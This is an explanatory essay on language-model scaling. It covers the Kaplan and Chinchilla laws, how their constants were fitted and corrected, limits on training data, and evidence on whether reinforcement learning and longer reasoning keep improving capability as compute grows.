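Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. They concluded that most of it should go into the model, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers later built GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, and trained each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

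### Why Chinchilla led to different advice

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too big for their compute budgets. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they found the lowest loss that any run had reached at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted one formula to all the results.

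| Estimate | Best number of parameters grows as compute to the power | Best number of tokens grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on the training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| One formula for all runs | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

To test their conclusion that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally as compute increases, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

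This was a prediction about a model that nobody had yet trained, which makes it better evidence than a close fit to old data. But the test was a single comparison between two large runs. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored its parameters more precisely. These two changes together helped in a smaller test, so the new division of compute can't explain all of the improvement.

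Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and used the losses partway through to estimate the results of shorter training. A model stopped early on that schedule does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end there, so they underestimated how well short training works. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the later study, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend in the best model size departs from a straight line as models grow.

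Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into lists of numbers, because the curves looked cleaner without them. One of their small networks had about 390,000 other parameters and 6.4 million embedding parameters, while in a network of 1.5 billion parameters the embeddings made up only about 5 percent. From the smaller network to the larger, the count grows about 3,750-fold without embeddings but only about 230-fold with them. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it does.

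Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but it minimizes loss only for a given training budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models cost less to run.

### The formula worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for all their runs is:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

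The constant 1.69 is the floor on the loss. The next term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the last is the extra loss from limited training text. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.94. If a developer uses ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.2-fold. The two terms shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86.

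| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 percent of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about a hundredfold increase. To keep removing the same share, a developer must keep multiplying compute, because adding a fixed amount removes a smaller share each time. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

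The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. A model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would reach that loss with about 30 percent of Gopher's compute, so dividing the compute budget better was worth as much as tripling it.

The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model could not reliably predict which of several reasonable words a writer would choose next. A loss of 1.69 equals the uncertainty of a choice among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. The floor depends on the kind of text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

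Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss curve must flatten before it reaches zero, but their formulas have no floor. Hoffmann's formula has a floor of 1.69. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points out that the two laws give similar results over the measured range and very different ones far beyond it. Starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the loss to 1.54 on Kaplan's slope and to 1.81 under Hoffmann's formula. Ord used Kaplan's slope to calculate that halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute. Under Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss, because half of 1.94 is below the floor.

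A model could keep making fewer errors in useful work even as its average loss approaches a floor. Most tokens are either easy to predict or inherently uncertain, and only a few depend on getting a difficult argument right, so a model could improve greatly on those few while its average loss hardly changed.

### How much the fitting matters

The floor is less certain than it looks. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published formula did not fit it well. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455, but justifying so narrow a range would have taken hundreds of thousands of training runs.

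The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs when they should have added them up. A fitting program adjusts the constants until further changes barely reduce the total error. Averaging made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit agrees better with the other two estimates of how to divide compute. But it puts the floor at about 1.82, which is higher than the loss the original formula predicts for a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. With the corrected constants, a tenfold increase in compute lowers Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.92.

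Fitting scaling laws is difficult enough that Weng (2026) covers it in a separate part of her review, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, with a toy simulation. The method of fixed compute budgets can also give biased answers. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* found this bias even in simulations without random noise and traced it to the choice of model sizes in the experiments.

A close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), two variants of the Chinchilla formula both accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in the data, yet one had three times the other's error on the most distant predictions. Forecasts also depend on which training runs are used for the fit. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), when every run in a fit had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, Kaplan's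 formula accounted for only about half the variation among models with other ratios, and Chinchilla's for 78 percent. So developers who now train far above 20 tokens per parameter can't rely on a curve fitted only at 20.

The broad result has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main conclusions survived when researchers deliberately distorted the parameter counts, even by fairly large amounts. Hoffmann and colleagues had also repeated their fixed-budget experiments on another collection of web text and on computer code, and again found nearly equal growth in parameters and tokens. So there is good evidence that loss falls predictably with compute, but much weaker evidence about what the loss will be after several more tenfold increases in compute.

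### When fresh text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used less than one pass through their data, so the formula assumes that the text is always new. Under the original constants, a developer with only 1.4 trillion tokens could not get the loss below 1.85, even with an infinitely large model. Ten times the compute with enough text achieves a loss almost as low.

The table shows why people worry about a "data wall". The last row requires 140 trillion tokens. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and projects that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million by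 adulthood.

Developers can go through the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They kept Chinchilla's form but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number that grows more slowly with each repetition:

effective tokens = unique tokens × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r ÷ 15.4))]

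Here *r* is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over the unique text are worth 3.7 times as much new text, almost as good as the full four times. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times and forty about 15 times. The value never exceeds 16.4 times, however much compute the developer uses. The paper also fits a similar penalty for making a model larger than its unique text can justify.

These penalties depend on the training method, though. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, more passes and more parameters eventually made the models worse, because they fitted the training text too closely. Much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, prevented this. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. With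 both changes, the models matched the baseline using about a fifth of the text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in many different orders, gain more from repeated text than ordinary language models do and overtake them given enough compute.

In both cases, extra compute had stopped helping under the old method and helped again once the method changed, which is what the compute bet requires. However, Kim and colleagues' main experiments used 200 million tokens, and leading models use at least 50,000 times as many. Extrapolating from their fitted curves suggests that the advantage lasts at larger scales, but similar extrapolations have been wrong before.

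### From compute to test scores

Few people care about loss for its own sake. The usual way to forecast a benchmark score is to predict the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss, so errors in both steps add up. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the middle step. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and found that a simple formula fitted twelve benchmarks:

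−log(accuracy) = A ÷ compute^α

The constants A and α differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, so progress speeds up and then slows down even though the formula stays the same. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. A score of 6 percent would then rise to 25, 50, 71, 84 and 92 percent with successive increases.

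Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about two percentage points. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

This is good evidence that capability on familiar tests can rise as regularly as loss falls. But a factor of 6.7 is only about 14 months of growth at the recent pace, and the largest runs used roughly one ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored within five points of guessing from their fits, because those results were too noisy. Forecasters therefore can't use the method to predict when a model will first solve a kind of problem that smaller models can't.

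In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. This is compatible with the results of Krajewski and colleagues, who kept the network design and data mixture the same throughout a series. One tenth of their main mixture came from a collection of mathematical reasoning, a far larger share than in ordinary web text. Their curve for school mathematics applies to models trained on that mixture, and a developer using a different mixture would need to fit another curve.

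### Why the curve is a power law

If researchers knew why loss follows a power law, they could say more about when the pattern will stop. Earlier theories don't help much. Many of them predicted that the excess loss would be inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 1 or 1/2, according to Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review*, while Hoffmann and colleagues measured a power of 0.28.

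One family of explanations derives the power law in loss from how often concepts occur in text. Suppose that a model learns concepts in order of frequency, and that the *k*th most common concept occurs in proportion to 1 ÷ k^(1+α). A model that has learned the first *n* concepts still makes errors on the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to something proportional to 1 ÷ n^α, so its loss follows a power law too. Returns diminish because each new concept comes up less often than the last.

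Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT think that geometry matters more. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space, and the network's width is the number of dimensions in that space. There are many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and the overlaps cause errors. In a space with *m* dimensions, the square of the typical overlap is about 1 ÷ m, so doubling the width should halve this part of the loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that the researchers measured an exponent of 0.91 in real models and 0.88 in Chinchilla's data.

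A model's parameters grow as its depth times the square of its width, so if depth grows in step with width, parameters grow as the cube of width. An error proportional to 1 ÷ width is then proportional to 1 ÷ parameters^0.33, close to the fitted exponent of 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula. Two further papers in Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* argue that layers reduce error mainly by averaging, as a group of independent guessers would, and that the pretraining objective itself makes loss fall slowly with training time, with an exponent of one third.

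Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), whose work the blog post *scaling laws* discusses, instead derive the exponent for data from two statistics of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer.

The explanations may each account for a different part of the loss, but improvement would end for a different reason under each. If frequencies in the text determine the slope, a developer could improve it by choosing better data. If crowded directions determine it, changing the data would have little effect, and that part of the loss would disappear once the model's width matched the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Chinchilla's width was 8,192, while vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands of tokens or more.

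### Where the measurements stop

Hoffmann and colleagues tested nine fixed compute budgets of up to 3e21 FLOP and trained Chinchilla with about 5.9e23. Grok 4's training run used more than 800 times as much compute as Chinchilla's, though part of it went to reinforcement learning. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models, because of the bend in their curves.

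More measurements of pretraining would narrow these uncertainties, but they can't show what another training method would do with the same compute. Lu argues that scaling laws remain useful as AI development changes because the compute in them is best understood as an abstract amount of work, whatever hardware or implementation performs it. That is a good reason to expect a pretraining law to hold with faster chips or more efficient software, but a much weaker reason to expect the same law in reinforcement learning, where the score depends on the task. Even pretraining loss is a poor guide to capability once developers add reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* describes OpenAI and Anthropic models with almost identical pretraining losses and very different capability scores. To find out how reinforcement learning scales, researchers have to vary its compute directly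 and fit new curves.

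## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale as pretraining did

Since 2024, leading developers have put much of their added compute into reinforcement learning (RL) and into letting models reason at length before they answer. This is the first large change of method since researchers fitted scaling laws to language models, so it is also the first real test of whether more compute still produces more capable models after such a change. Scores have clearly risen with both uses of compute, but it is much less clear how much compute the next improvement will take. A method can become too expensive to continue even if it still works.

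### How attempts become learning

RL usually starts from a pretrained model and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, training goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 16.
2. A program scores each attempt, typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the score of each attempt.
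4. It then changes the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt matches the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

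Reinforcement learning (RL) uses about as much compute per token as pretraining. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes six, for a total of about eight, compared with six in pretraining. But each token gives the model much less information, which Ord measures in bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A well-trained model can already predict most of the text, so late in pretraining each token supplies only about 3 bits. An RL attempt marked right or wrong supplies at most one bit, however long it is, and less than half a bit if the model succeeds only a tenth of the time. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For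 a programming task that takes a million tokens, the difference is about three-millionfold.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and don't measure what it does learn. Some bits are also more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a solution works matters more than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. Partial credit for unfinished work can supply additional information.

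The gap alone also can't explain why RL would show weaker returns as compute grows. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve would start further to the right but rise just as steeply. The curve would be shallower only if the model learned less from each unit of compute as training went on, which can happen when its attempts get longer. While the Chinese company DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, an early public reasoning model, the average attempt grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. A score that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in steps will then rise by half that amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Ord accepted this correction when a reader suggested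 it.

### Curves with a ceiling

The largest public experiment on RL scaling took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 aside for testing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

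score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30 percent, its ceiling is 60 percent and B is 1. It scores 45 percent at the midpoint, 57 percent with ten times that compute and 59.7 percent with a hundred times. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve looks almost straight in the middle, then flattens near the ceiling, where more compute adds almost nothing.

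In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results closely matched the prediction. The test was realistic in size, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero also took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, on older chips. However, R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining. The test also predicted results at only twice the compute, which is much easier than predicting them at a hundred times.

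The ceiling depended on the training setup. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent of the test problems. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, or using larger batches of problems, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, much as in the earlier example, where method B trailed at small scale.

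A flattening RL curve may only mean that something in the setup needs fixing. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, including the one without the more precise arithmetic, so the gain from 52 to 61 percent probably came from repairing a numerical fault in a weaker recipe. Their formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, which the model goes through many times. Hoffmann and colleagues increased both the model size and the amount of text when they worked out how pretraining scales, so a fair comparison would have to let the model and the problem set grow in RL too.

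### Larger models and more pretraining

Researchers who varied model size found a different curve. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the share of test problems a model failed was proportional to 1 ÷ compute^k. If k were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 21 percent of the remaining failures.

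The exponent k depends on the number of parameters N:

k = K ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

K is the limit that k approaches as models grow, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half of K. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage grew slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, though, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one, because a smaller model can take more training steps on the same compute budget. Results from models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the largest model's performance well, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the total amount of training stayed the same, repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times did. A shortage of problems is therefore less urgent than a shortage of text.

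Tan and colleagues' formula has no ceiling below a perfect score, unlike the one Khatri and colleagues fitted. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such curves can be told apart. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics alone and another on mathematics and programming. They then fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run. One was S-shaped and the other was log-linear, meaning that the score rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted almost perfectly, so the first 200 steps gave a forecaster no way to tell which would predict later scores better. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run flattened as the S-shaped curve had predicted.

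RL also depends on the pretraining that comes before it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to vary both, because similar experiments on large language models would cost too much. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and taught them to write out possible continuations. They then ran RL on chess puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move was right. For a given amount of RL compute, lower pretraining loss reliably led to a higher score. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text, stopping at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

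This doesn't conflict with reports of leading models with similar pretraining losses and very different abilities, since Shen and colleagues kept the rest of the training the same. It does mean a poor result from more RL may reflect too little pretraining. In their chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL rose with the budget, from 5 to 32 percent for the model with 20 million parameters. A developer who puts all additional compute into one stage will therefore underestimate what compute can do. But the RL runs used at most about 1e20 FLOP, so the best share for a leading model could be quite different.

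Scaling patterns also appear in RL outside language models, where *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute. This helps a developer plan a larger run, but it doesn't show how much a language model would gain from one.

### Ord's arithmetic

The leading companies have published far less than these researchers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. One graph plots the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but a later version of the graphs has relative numbers, which show that each axis covers roughly a hundredfold increase.

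Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used the slopes to compare the two ways of spending compute:

| Use of compute | Score before and after a 100-fold increase | Points gained per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100-fold |
| RL training | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,000-fold |

Ord rounds the slope for RL to half the slope for inference, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, gaining 60 points takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute. A difference of 1.5 points in the slope, which he had to read off a graph, more than doubles this estimate. OpenAI's later model, o3, gives the estimate some support. Scores on another version of AIME rose from 26 to 88 percent over four tenfold increases in RL compute, first with o1 and then with o3, an average of 15.5 points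 per tenfold increase.

If Ord is right, multiplying RL by ten should improve results about as much as tripling inference, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a programming test and a science test. That would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord guesses that figure from the pattern itself, so it can't be used to confirm the pattern.

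The slope for inference seems fairly typical. Ord found about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Some models' scores on some tests level off below 80 percent or improve more slowly.

Although RL improves performance slowly as its compute grows, developers could at first scale it up with little effect on total training compute, because they started with so little of it. Suppose RL takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Ten times more RL then raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9 percent. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, ten times more raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had already reached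 the level of its pretraining compute. In November 2025, Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, but no further gains at such low cost after that.

Ord also estimated how much more RL compute would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute up to GPT-4. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he arrives at a millionfold increase in RL. This estimate is much less reliable than the comparison with inference, because he multiplies one rough exponent by another. If RL needed only one and a half times as many tenfold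 increases, the answer would be about 30,000-fold.

### How much comes from longer answers

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches it to make use of longer ones. Ord separated the two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version commonly called Sonnet 3.6. For each test he drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far Sonnet 3.6 fell below that line. He counted this distance as the direct effect of RL, and the rest of the improvement as the effect of longer answers.

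| Test | Points from RL at the same length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Anyone using the model at this level pays for the extra tokens on every question. Ord concludes that RL has mainly let companies use inference compute to get better answers.

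The comparison assumes that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. If the underlying model had also improved, the direct effect of RL would be even smaller than in the table. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to each cause, using the same data. They measured the direct effect of RL by Sonnet 3.7's score with its separate reasoning turned off. But in that mode Sonnet 3.7 still wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's, which made the direct effect look larger.

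Dividing the credit between RL and longer answers can also mislead. Without RL, Sonnet 3.6 could not make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so most of the gain needed both. The table does show who pays for the improvement and how often.

### Whether RL raises the limit

Critics of Ord's analysis think it leaves out the main reason for RL, which is to raise the score at which a model levels off when given more time to answer. Ord's exchange rate seems to imply that a model with hardly any RL could match one with 10,000 times as much if it had 100 times longer to answer, which is hard to believe for tasks the weaker model can't do at all.

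Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve with enough effort. It adds that RL enables models to do other tasks that no amount of inference would have made possible before, including many of those in METR's measure of task length. Ord replies to his critics that these tasks need long answers too, so the developer pays for the RL and users then pay for the inference.

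Researchers can test whether RL raises the limit on what a model can solve by letting the model attempt each problem many times. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If RL raises the limit, pass@N should increase even when N is very large. Cheng and colleagues found that on mathematics, RL usually raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, both measures improved. RL training on mathematics raised single-attempt success there from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent.

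Both results can occur because RL changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses the only strategy that solves a certain problem. The model then has about a 10 percent chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the strategy a hundred times more common, the model is almost certain to solve the problem within the same number of attempts. If RL instead suppresses the strategy in favour of ones that suit most problems, the model may never solve this one. On hard chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL promoted correct moves that the model had almost never considered, but also reinforced wrong ones.

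So RL can extend what a model can do in practice without giving it an entirely new way of reasoning. Pass@1024 also overstates how useful the model is without RL, because a user who receives 1,024 answers still has to find the right one. This is easy where a program can check answers and very hard in most other work. The critics are therefore probably right that RL makes more tasks possible, though the published experiments don't show that its effect on the limit of what a model can do grows steadily with compute.

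### How steep the RL curve has to be

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure itself. OpenAI's graphs contain few points, and outsiders don't know training details that could change the slope. They also can't easily check whether the leading companies' models follow the same line. Ord argues that competitors would have pulled ahead if their RL scaled much better, but a company could also fall behind or catch up for other reasons.

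Better methods could greatly reduce the compute RL needs. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO in their experiments, although these used much less compute than OpenAI did. If a better method doubled the slope in OpenAI's graph, RL would need about 100 times more compute to go from 20 to 80 percent, the same as inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL for o1 and o3, when RL was still a small part of the cost.

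The slope may be poor partly because attempts got longer. If they lengthened in proportion to the number of steps, that alone would halve the slope, which is exactly the difference between OpenAI's two graphs. The match could be a coincidence, since OpenAI hasn't published how its attempts grew. But developers can control length. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and scored higher still.

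A steeper curve means that each tenfold increase in RL compute brings more improvement, but it does not make the increase less expensive. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, each further tenfold increase in RL compute greatly raises the total cost of training.

### The falling cost of a fixed result

If future gains depend mostly on inference, they will be expensive. Ord estimates that a typical step between GPT generations would require about 1,000 times more inference, which would raise the price of a $20 monthly subscription to $20,000 for the same amount of use. He thinks most people would pay at most about ten times what they pay now. His critics expect customers to pay much more for a system that can finish longer and more valuable tasks, at least while it remains cheaper than hiring a person.

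But the price of any particular result falls quickly. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would offset a thousandfold increase in inference in three to four and a half years.

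Several changes contribute to the decline:

- Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which is known as distillation.
- Models learn to reason more briefly, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.
- Better software and newer chips make each token cheaper to produce.

Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, and that they do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. The real decline may therefore be slower than test results suggest. Models below a certain size probably also can't handle long, varied tasks, however good their training.

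These savings address Ord's worry that high costs will persist, but they don't make the next improvement cheap when it first appears. The most capable systems may always need a lot of inference, and everyone else may get the same results affordably a few years later. The savings also come largely from better methods, so a forecaster who relies on them is counting on methods to improve as well as on compute.

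### The same shape, at an unknown price

Companies have published some graphs that support Amodei's claim to Patel of log-linear gains on a wide variety of RL tasks. Meta reports that success rates on its RL training problems grew log-linearly, both for a single attempt and for at least one success in 16 attempts, and that performance improved smoothly on problems held out of training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an RL system designed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" and shows its progress on contest mathematics and two programming tests.

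This is good evidence that large RL runs can keep improving a model, but "log-linear" doesn't specify how quickly it improves. A gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute is log-linear, and so is a gain of 30. Amodei's claim that the line is straight is therefore compatible with Ord's claim that it isn't steep. Meta also counts training steps instead of FLOP. If attempts get longer during training, compute grows faster than the number of steps, and the same results would look less impressive plotted against compute. Test scores can't exceed 100 percent, so a straight line must eventually bend, and Cheng and colleagues showed that it may do so with little warning.

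Amodei's reference to a wide variety of tasks matters more to the question of whether additional compute makes AI more capable. When Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the models improved on other mathematics tests, from school problems to AIME, but barely on programming or science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect outside mathematics depended on the model. After identical training, the scores of Qwen and Gemma models often moved in opposite directions on the same task. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model.

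A company can get around narrow transfer by training its models on many more kinds of task, as Amodei says Anthropic is doing. More compute would then still produce more capable systems, but someone would have to build the training tasks first. In pretraining, a larger run improved the model on thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen. Ord suspects that RL gives much less of this unplanned improvement because it provides so little information per unit of compute. To test that, a company would have to publish how scores on tasks very different from its training tasks change with RL compute. Meta's graph of held-out problems is a start, though Meta doesn't say how much those problems differ from the ones it trained on.

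## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods and data

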